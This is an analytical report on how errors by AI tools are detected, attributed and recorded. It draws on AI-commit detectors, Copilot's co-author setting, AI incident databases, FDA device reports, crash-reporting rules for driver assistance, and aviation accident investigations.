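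The detectors performed poorly on agents that were not in their training data. One that relied on vocabulary scored 0.859 when its training data included Claude Code, but only 0.524 on Claude Code's commits when its training data did not, which is barely better than guessing. Another still had an AUC of 0.702 without Claude Code in its training data, but it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold that had worked best for the other agents.

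Performance also changed over time for a detector trained once, in June 2025. Its AUC for Copilot's commits was 0.83 that July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026. The researchers suspect the dip came from a change in the standard text that Copilot's workflow adds to messages. If so, anyone using the detector to estimate how much code Copilot writes could have reported that the amount fell and then recovered, when only the wording of the messages had changed.

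So premise 4 largely holds for a single unsigned commit in a public repository. A detector can suggest which commits to look at first, but a two-in-three chance of being wrong is too high to justify entering "AI" on a form. The evidence covers only public projects. Tom's employer might be able to ask him, and Copilot's maker might have a log of the tool's suggestions.

### Why developers disclose or withhold AI use

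Kraishan (2025) argues in *The AI Attribution Paradox* that open-source projects value openness about where code came from, but that developers who admit to using AI may expect more criticism. Kraishan examined 14,300 commits made between 2023 and 2025. Of the commit messages, 29.5% explicitly described something as written or generated by an AI, another 1.0% acknowledged an AI's help in weaker terms, and 64.8% only mentioned a tool.

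The paper doesn't show that most developers conceal their AI use. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so the paper's figure of 95.2% involving AI reflects the search terms. Many of the messages that only mention a tool are about the tool as a product, such as "Adding Copilot support". A developer who used AI and said nothing would probably not be in the sample.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison between tools. Explicit disclosure appeared in 80.5% of the commits associated with Claude and 9.0% of those associated with Copilot. Claude Code adds its disclosure line automatically, so a developer who never changes the default hasn't chosen disclosure as a strategy, which is how Kraishan presents it. Automatic lines may also explain part of the increase in explicit disclosure, from almost none in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025.

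Commits that explicitly disclosed AI use attracted 23% more questions and 21% more comments, while the tone of the discussion stayed neutral. These are correlations, and developers may be more likely to use AI for larger or stranger changes, which may also prompt more questions. Still, extra questions take time to answer, and a developer with a deadline might prefer to avoid them.

Developers may have more to lose by disclosing AI use at work. Some employers allow only certain AI tools, and some open-source projects restrict AI tools or require contributors to declare them. A developer who used a tool their company had banned would have little reason to disclose it, so the uses that most need checking may be among the least likely to be recorded as AI work.

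### Copilot's changing default

In spring 2026, many developers found that Microsoft had decided for them whether their commits would credit Copilot. Its editor, Visual Studio Code, has a setting that adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commit messages. The setting was off by default in March, but on 16 April Microsoft changed the default so that the line would appear whenever Copilot had contributed. According to heise online's *WTF*, this was meant to include inline suggestions as well as work by agents.

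The feature didn't work as intended. *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* (Rudra, 2026) reported that the line appeared on commits people had written entirely without Copilot. According to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, it appeared even for users who had switched off the editor's AI features. One developer complained that the unannounced change could make them appear to have used an AI their company had not approved.

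Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation". He said there was no ill intent and that some customers expected the editor to mark AI-generated code. He also confirmed that testers had caught the bug before release. Microsoft switched the setting's default back to off.

These changes would affect any count of Copilot's mistakes that relies on its signature. A developer who accepted the same number of suggestions each week could have had unsigned commits in March, signed ones in late April and unsigned ones again in May. The false lines create the opposite problem by putting Copilot's name next to flaws that a person wrote. The Georgia Tech counts above stop in March, before the change, but anyone who uses signatures for later counts will have to allow for it.

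The episode also shows that inline suggestions can be recorded, because the editor inserts the suggested text itself and can note this when the programmer commits the file. Even a correct co-author line wouldn't show which of Tom's lines of code came from Copilot, but it would give an investigator a reason to ask. Whether the co-author line appears depends largely on the default setting, and Horikawa and colleagues report that Microsoft changed that default in three consecutive releases.

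## What incident databases and reporting rules record

The third premise is that incident records list the error as the human's. VA inspectors searched the agency's safety reports for AI and found none, but this is weak support because nobody knows how many of those reports involved an AI error. Errors known to be an AI's are hard to find and trace, so the best evidence is who decides that an event belongs in the records and what the form lets that person enter.

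### How the two best-known AI databases find cases

The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". The OECD monitor's definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. Neither definition excludes AI mistakes that a person approved, so the definitions would not explain a shortage of such cases in the databases.

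The database's sources are a more likely explanation. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by the time of their study, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about AI failures that they happen to read.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, and that contributors were not rewarded. According to Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, the most prolific submitters are or were editors of the database. Its contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people happen to read.

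The OECD monitor relies less on volunteers. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The software processes news four days at a time, so it may count an article that appears a week after the first reports as a second incident. It also includes general stories about a type of harm.

These quirks can change a count considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained. A database can thus list the same event several times and still miss most events of that kind.

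Both methods start from an article that already mentions AI, so the databases can't be used to test the third premise. A signed error is included only after somebody has worked out that an AI was involved, and the dispute is about the errors for which nobody has. News coverage can also attribute a human mistake to an AI, as it did after the strike on the school in Minab, which has its own entry in the OECD monitor.

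The companies involved rarely supply the missing details either. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged public statements in which a developer or user of the AI acknowledges the incident. Richards and colleagues found such a statement for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. For the rest, readers must rely on a journalist's account of what the AI did, and the journalist probably has not seen the logs.

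### Where a signed error drops out

The funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe has six filters. The table follows Maria's email and a chatbot's public insult through them.

| Filter | What has to happen | Chatbot insults a customer | Maria's $180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | The customer reads the insult | The customer gets a bill for $480 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | Obvious to everyone | Nobody does |
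| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The customer takes a screenshot | The complaint log says "staff error" |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A journalist sees the screenshot | The log stays inside the company |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A volunteer submits the article | There is no article |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Probably | Doubtful for a $300 loss |

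Maria's error fails the second filter but still passes the third. The company makes and keeps a record of the error, but the record gives the wrong cause. The $180 error is therefore missing from the count of AI errors and is added to the count of staff errors. If the company later compared the two counts to decide whether its assistant was more reliable than its staff, the same mistake would distort both.

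Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at each stage multiply. This can distort comparisons between kinds of AI. Suppose a chatbot that talks directly to customers and an assistant that drafts emails each cause 1,000 harmful errors, and each of the five filters other than attribution lets through half of the cases that reach it. Suppose also that people recognise half of the chatbot's errors as an AI's, but only 2% of the assistant's, because a person signed the emails. About 16 of the chatbot's errors would reach the database, but fewer than one of the assistant's would. Judging by the database, the assistant would seem far safer, even though both products caused the same number of harmful errors.

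How often people recognize AI errors in work that someone has signed is unknown, and it surely varies. The wording reveals a few of them. Agarwal and Nene mention an entry in another public database, the AIAAIC Repository, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. Authors had put their names to those papers, and the journals had screened them. Readers could presumably tell from the wording that a chatbot had written the text. A wrong fee or drug dose has no wording that would show this. Agarwal and Nene also think the journal case falls outside the OECD's definition of an incident, so a database using that definition might have excluded it.

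Finding an AI's errors can take a lot of work when a clinician writes the record. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study in Kenya in which reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary care clinics where a language model advised clinicians. The reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation.

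If the other 48 were absent because clinicians rejected them, the catch rate was about 42%. That isn't certain, and some clinicians may have reached the model's wrong conclusion on their own. The advice also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI.

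The reviewers could count the 67 because they had the model's recommendations as well as the notes. Someone with only the notes would have seen 67 poor clinical decisions. The trial found no serious harm, so journalists would have had little to write about, and the public databases would probably have recorded nothing.

The knowledge needed to attribute an error is also spread among several people. Maria's customer knows the fee was wrong, Maria knows where it came from, and the assistant's maker may have the draft. Wei and Heim cite American pesticide reporting as a way to handle this. A person who falls ill may not know which chemical caused it, so farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies all report or share data. For AI, Wei and Heim recommend that developers also take reports from their own users. Some developers have no channel for reports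 of harm, and existing forms don't always record what harm occurred.

### The American medical-device database

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a much older system for medical devices, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. For manufacturers, a reportable event is a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. An event can be reportable even if user error caused it.

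Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Their dataset links 823 devices to 943 reports, of which 857 are classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Two types of product account for 594 of the reports: a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

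Babic and colleagues read the descriptions and found many cases classified on the form as device problems but attributed to a person in the text. In one "malfunction" of the glucose monitor, the user had put in expired test strips. In another, the user realised that the mistake was his own. A heart-scan analysis missed a patient's problem, and the patient later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, but its investigation traced the wrong result to an analyst's mistake, not the software. According to the reports, neither of the two deaths resulted from a device failure.

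Contrary to the third premise, uncertainty about who was responsible seems to have led to an unwarranted report about the device in the heart-scan case. Babic and colleagues had thought such uncertainty might lead companies to report too little.

The difference plausibly comes from what each form starts with. Every MAUDE report is about a product, so reporters suspect the product first. The event types are malfunction, injury and death, and the database has no field for mistakes by analysts or technicians. Maria's colleague started with an email that had a person's name under it and a menu that included "staff error". In both cases, the easiest entry was the one the form was built around. The third premise is therefore plausible for complaint logs, clinical notes and other records organised around a person's work, but it fails for many reports in a database organised around devices.

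### Blaming the device is different from blaming the AI

Attributing an incident to a device doesn't show that its AI made a mistake. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. In that analysis, 93% of the events were attributed to the device and 7% to how people used it. But 184 of the 266 reports concerned one model of mammography machine, and many of the events were mechanical problems, such as parts that moved unexpectedly or broke. Only 25 events (9%) came mainly from an algorithm producing a wrong or inaccurate result.

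The same analysis found that use problems were about 4.2 times as likely as device problems to have harmed someone (10 of 18, compared with 33 of 248). With only 18 use problems, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7. The reporting rules may explain part of the difference. A manufacturer has to report a harmless malfunction if a repeat could seriously injure someone, but a user who makes a harmless mistake may never tell anyone. The use problems that reach MAUDE are therefore probably more harmful than most.

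Missing information makes it even harder to separate the AI's part in an incident from everyone else's. Babic and colleagues checked four basic fields and compared AI devices with medical devices in general.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
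| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts (610 of 943 reports) give 65%. The gap between AI devices and the rest is large with either figure. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. In one report, the maker of the glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

The date of an error matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because developers keep changing the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received version updates. Without the date, an investigator may not know which version produced the error or whether an update has already fixed it.

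### When "user error" is the right label

Some of the people named in these reports did make the mistake. Putting expired strips into a glucose monitor is the user's error by the origin test, and a company that blamed its algorithm for the wrong reading would look for a fault that wasn't there. The analyst's mistake in the heart-scan case was also a human error, even though the patient and the doctor received it as the product's result. Reclassifying every "user error" in MAUDE as an AI error would make the database less accurate.

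Other cases resemble the draft that Maria misread over the phone. Five of the 266 reports came from people who had used a home heart monitor while having a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm", meaning a regular heartbeat. At least one of them delayed going to hospital. The monitor can detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and a person's heartbeat can be regular during a heart attack. The manufacturer called these events use errors.

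"User error" fairly describes where the mistake began, since the result may well have been correct. But five people read "normal" in much the same dangerous way, which is also a reason to change the wording on the screen, as Chapanis changed the controls of the B-17. The three-field scheme would record the misreading as human in origin and put the confusing message under the chance to catch it. A single label of "user error" leaves out the confusing message.

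Manufacturers also have an interest in the label, and they filed 241 of the 266 reports. Babic and colleagues point out that there is very little oversight of the reports, so regulators and researchers mostly have to accept them as written. Babic and colleagues suggest independently investigating serious injuries and deaths before anyone files the report. That would be expensive for 943 reports and impossible for the 180,000 that the VA's system receives each year, but realistic for a few dozen serious cases.

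### Errors that never become a device report

MAUDE can overstate the device's part in the events it records and still miss most of the AI's mistakes, because someone has to suspect the device before filing a report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) lists failure to recognise a device's link to an adverse event among the known reasons for under-reporting, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting. Failure to recognise the link is an example of Mengesha and colleagues' attribution filter, and it occurs here despite decades of mandatory reporting.

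Suppose a radiologist reads a scan with an AI that marks suspected bleeds. The AI marks nothing and the radiologist signs a normal report, but the patient has a bleed. The hospital sees a missed diagnosis by the radiologist. The radiologist has no reason to call the AI broken, since it was supposed to assist and is known to miss some bleeds.

One patient's outcome may not be enough to show that the AI malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts the chance of a disease at 80% for a patient who turns out not to have it. The device might be working perfectly, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. If it gave 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, something would clearly be wrong. But MAUDE collects reports one event at a time, and no single doctor sees the pattern.

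Doctors may also stop using a bad product without reporting it. Babic and colleagues compare this to crime statistics, which can include arrests but not undetected offences.

The number of devices with no reports is consistent with these explanations but doesn't prove them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 adverse events for 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other 94.8% may be safe, little used or badly monitored. MAUDE doesn't record how much each device is used, so nobody can tell which from the reports. Babic and colleagues add that the two products with the most reports may simply have conscientious manufacturers, much as coding tools look worse when they label the code they write.

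Reports about AI devices are hard to find. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) report that most of the device databases they searched, in several countries, do not mark which devices use AI. The standard naming systems for medical devices have no term for it. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices by hand, but it is unclear how much AI a device needs to qualify, and the researchers doubted whether some of the entries belonged there. They tried language-processing software on the reports, but it wasn't accurate enough, so they had to screen the reports by hand.

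### What recalls add

Recalls offer a partial check on the reports, because a manufacturer can discover a fault that no user has reported. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

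A search of both sources found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, although these records are meant to reveal problems serious enough for a recall. The search may have missed some reports, because matching devices by name is unreliable. Manufacturers may also have found some faults in their own tests and fixed them before anyone had trouble.

In the study's summary, Ren and colleagues describe use-related deviations as the most frequent trigger for recalls, a finding that has attracted interest. The data are less clear, because the researchers recorded whether anyone had ever reported a given kind of problem with a device, which doesn't show that the problem caused the recall. There were reports of usage problems for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10, and one device could appear in all three groups.

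Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with a reported usage problem and 38% of those with a reported output problem. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem multiplied the hazard of recall (roughly, the chance of a recall at any given time) by 3.33. The plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

Another study, published in JAMA Health Forum, pointed more towards faults in the devices. It examined 182 recall events involving 60 AI devices and found that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or losses of function, according to MedTech Dive. The two studies classified problems differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if a doctor accepted a wrong result, the case could reasonably go under either "usage" or "diagnostic error", and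 neither label would show what happened.

### What the law requires companies to report

A law could make companies look for the AI's part in an error even when nobody would report it voluntarily. The EU's AI Act goes furthest towards this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Article 73 requires both providers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that deploy them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". These providers report to the EU's AI Office, but Article 55 does not require organisations that use their models to do so.

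Covering deployers helps with signed errors, because a hospital is more likely than a software company to learn that a patient was harmed. But the duty doesn't help much if the hospital believes its doctor made the mistake. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. The authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports, so even good reporting might not give outsiders a count.

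The Act separately requires providers to monitor their products after release. This monitoring could reveal errors that no single user would notice, such as an assistant repeatedly confusing two machines. But neither the Act nor its code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies how to analyse the data, and whether a provider can trace an error will depend on which logs it kept.

The American state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the state to publish the reports. The California law also sets up a hotline for the public, as Wei and Heim note, but a caller would need to know that an AI was involved.

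Sources disagree on how many other places require AI incident reports. Wei and Heim listed China and South Korea alongside the EU and California in November 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York had such a mandate. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a mandate. The Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government, which would not include a wrong fee or a missed symptom, and to give users a way to report problems. Some industries also have their own rules, such as crash reporting for automated cars.

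Suppose an American doctor signs a note in which a general-purpose chat tool has written the wrong drug, and the patient dies. The state laws wouldn't apply, because they cover catastrophes far larger than one death and the hospital isn't a developer of advanced models. MAUDE would apply only if the tool counted as a medical device. The hospital would probably investigate the death as a medication error, and no AI-specific rule described here would require it to ask who or what first wrote the drug's name.

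## Cars and aircraft: what recorders showed about operator error

When a car crashes in the United States, the manufacturer may have to tell the government that automation was running shortly beforehand. Cars and airliners also carry devices that record what the controls did. Investigators can therefore check an account that blames the operator against data recorded at the time, which nobody could do with Maria's email.

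### The 30-second rule

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers fully automated cars and *Level 2* systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible.

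The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The company must report within five days of learning of the crash, even if it learned from a news story or a lawsuit and hasn't checked the claim.

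The 2025 amendment narrowed the reporting rule for Level 2 driver-assistance systems. A crash no longer counts just because a car needed towing. Companies also used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. Comparisons of counts from before and after June 2025 need to allow for the change.

The 30 seconds matter because driver assistance often switches off just before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot switched off less than a second before the first impact. If the form had recorded only who was in control at impact, the entry would often have been "the driver", although the car had steered itself towards the obstacle for most of the approach. NHTSA didn't suggest that Tesla designed Autopilot this way to shift blame.

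The drivers had time to act, since in crashes with video they could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet Tesla's check for driver attention had found no problem with most of these drivers. All 11 had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and nine got no warning about their attention until the last minute of the drive.

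A crash can be reportable even if the automation didn't cause it. For example, a crash is reportable if a driver switches off Autopilot, drives for 20 seconds and hits a wall hard enough to set off the airbag. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). Preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) include data from the car showing that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

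### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classifies 956 crashes where Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use.

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
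| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
| Driver may have cancelled the steering unknowingly | 111 | 0 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving beta, a more capable Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 81 crashes in the "unrelated" row are a useful check on allegations against a machine. They make up 8% of all the crashes but seven of the 29 fatal ones, so people had wrongly suspected Autopilot in nearly a quarter of the deadly cases. (With only 29 fatal crashes, that share is rough.)

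Even with video, event recorders and data logs, the investigators couldn't classify 66 (15%) of the 446 crashes they assessed in detail. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with logs for some, and couldn't classify 65 (13%). Comparing these shares doesn't show how useful the logs were, because the two groups contained different crashes and a manufacturer's written description may look conclusive when it isn't.

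The 111 crashes with cancelled steering resemble the B-17 pilots' trouble with their switches. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. In the detailed group, 43 of the 55 cars crashed less than five seconds later. A police officer who found such a car in a ditch would see a driver who had let it drift off the road, but the log showed that the driver may not have known the car had stopped steering.

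### Inattentive drivers and a defective design

In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where they could identify the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. On their own, these figures make the crashes look like simple careless driving.

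NHTSA nevertheless found a safety defect. Autopilot's controls were "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement", and people crashed while meeting every requirement Tesla used to check on them. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. When drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other systems tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed steering. Its name also suggested that the driver wasn't in control, while competitors used words such as "assist".

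NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) calls the result "foreseeable misuse". Drivers will predictably become inattentive when a system does most of the driving and rarely prompts them to pay attention, so the design partly causes their inattention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and immediately opened another to see whether the remedy worked.

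This finding would fit the three-field form better than a menu of causes. One field would record that the driver had a chance to catch the error and didn't, along with the weak warnings, because they affected that chance. The origin is more debatable, because Tesla could say that a Level 2 system isn't meant to recognise every obstacle, so failing to brake for a fire engine is a known limitation and not an error. As with the return deadline missing from Maria's email, whether this counts as a machine error depends on what the machine should have done.

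The NTSB divides causes in a way that Leveson would probably dislike. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concerns a Tesla that drove under a turning lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. Data from the car showed that Autopilot was on. The report gives the "probable cause" as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It lists the design that allowed this inattention only as a contributing factor. Still, the finding includes both the drivers' errors and the design, and the NTSB has no reason to protect either side. It doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

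### Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

Tesla's cars send the company crash data over the mobile network, but NHTSA found that they mostly do so only when the crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. If the same were true of Autopilot crashes, Tesla would automatically receive data on fewer than one in five.

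Autopilot crashes probably differ from other crashes, since people often use Autopilot on fast roads, where crashes tend to be harder. The 18% figure therefore shows that the gap could be large, but doesn't measure it. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, some of them severe, for which Tesla received no notice from the cars. This can happen because a car has no signal or the impact breaks its antenna. Tesla's published safety figures also leave out milder crashes, because they typically give miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device.

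Other manufacturers may know much less. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars, killing three people. Ford learned of the first almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the second about a month after the crash, when NTSB investigators asked it for details.

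The recordings had gaps too. In the first crash, the BlueCruise computer saved nothing, and the data the car was sending to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In the second, the computer saved only the last two seconds. According to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. Nearly all new American cars have an event recorder, but no federal rule requires it to store whether driver assistance was active. The European Union requires recorders that would in effect capture this.

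The NTSB had asked for such a rule in 2017. In April 2026, it told NHTSA that it had closed those requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them with new ones (NTSB, 2026). It now wants every new Level 2 car to record the status of its driver-assistance system and to notify the manufacturer of a reportable crash.

These differences distort the Standing General Order's database by making manufacturers that detect their crashes look worse than those that don't. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars may crash more often with the system on, but Tesla also has far better means of detecting crashes, and 83% of its reports began with data sent by the car.

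Mileage would help separate the two explanations, but companies don't have to report it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure.

### Fatal crashes in the news without the automation

The order has produced some direct evidence for premise 3, that the record names the human. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) took the time, city and type of car from the public version of Tesla's reports and matched them to fatal crashes that local media had covered as ordinary accidents. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) reported a total of 236 Tesla crashes with driver assistance for July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected to the technology. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged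 in three more fatal crashes*.

An incident database built from news would have missed the automation in all of these crashes. The federal database included it because the law required the manufacturer to report what the car had recorded. But a match shows only that the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Some of these crashes may turn out like the one in Katy, and others may have been another driver's fault. Lambert acknowledges that the monthly record may also reflect more driving with the system on.

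Outsiders can't easily tell what part the AI played in a crash, because the order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to work, and the description of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA can read the full reports, so it is much better placed than the public to judge. It is still investigating 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, and escalated that investigation in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*.

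### Aircraft automation before the 737 MAX

Airliners have carried crash-resistant recorders by law for more than half a century. One stores flight data, including control movements, and another stores cockpit sound, so investigators could study pilots' trouble with automation long before cars had any.

In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. While the crew pushed the nose down to land, the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it, and the aircraft eventually climbed steeply and stalled. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a team to study how crews and automation work together. Its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, drew on accidents, incidents and pilots' confidential reports.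 The team found that crews often misunderstood what the automation was doing or why, and traced this to design, training and regulation as well as to the pilots.

For *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. Pilots were still confusing the automation's modes, and some relied too much on the automation.

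The observed flights are the most useful part for studying how often crews catch their errors. A trained observer sits in the cockpit and notes the crew's errors, including those the crew corrects. Accident reports leave out the corrected errors, and voluntary reports include only those somebody chose to send. The group's first finding was that pilots often deal with risks before they cause harm, and that the aviation system depends on this.

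### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX dived into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS was software that followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. It measured the aircraft's angle with a single sensor, and Boeing hadn't described it in the pilots' manual.

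The flight recorder stored the pilots' commands to the tail separately from the automatic ones. It showed that the software repeatedly pushed the nose down and that the crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. Without separate records of the two kinds of command, investigators would have had much less evidence that the crew had been countering the software.

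The same aircraft had nearly crashed the night before, when another crew faced the same fault. They caught the machine's error, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned disagreeing instruments and a warning light. It left out the two things the next crew most needed to know, which were that the stall warning had shaken the control column for most of the flight and that cutting the power to the motor had saved the aircraft. Engineers worked on the faults in the entry and returned the aircraft to service.

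Boeing pointed out publicly that November that an existing procedure covered the problem, and that the preliminary report didn't record whether the second crew had followed it. That made pilot error a plausible explanation. Then an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its recorder showed that this crew had cut the power to the motor, as the procedure required. They then couldn't move the tail enough by hand, the power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the crash.

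Investigators still disagreed about the crew after analysing the Ethiopian Airlines recording. It also showed that the engines had stayed near take-off power, and the high speed made the tail much harder to move by hand. The NTSB agreed with Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, that MCAS was a cause, but objected that it said too little about the crew's performance. Indonesia's report on the Lion Air crash had listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. Both sets of investigators could confidently identify which tail movements the software had caused, but how well the crews should have coped remained a matter of judgement, much as it was for the pilots of Air France 447.

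After the Lion Air crash, the FAA also had enough data to estimate that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that investigated the aircraft, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. That would be a catch rate of 99%, compared with about a third for the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages, but it was still far too low for an error that could destroy an aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying with a reminder to pilots about the procedure, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

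### What office work lacks

Aviation has all three things that made these corrections possible, and American driver assistance has some of them.

| | Airliners | American cars with Level 2 systems | Office drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Required by law | Common, but needn't record whether the system was on | Often only the final text |
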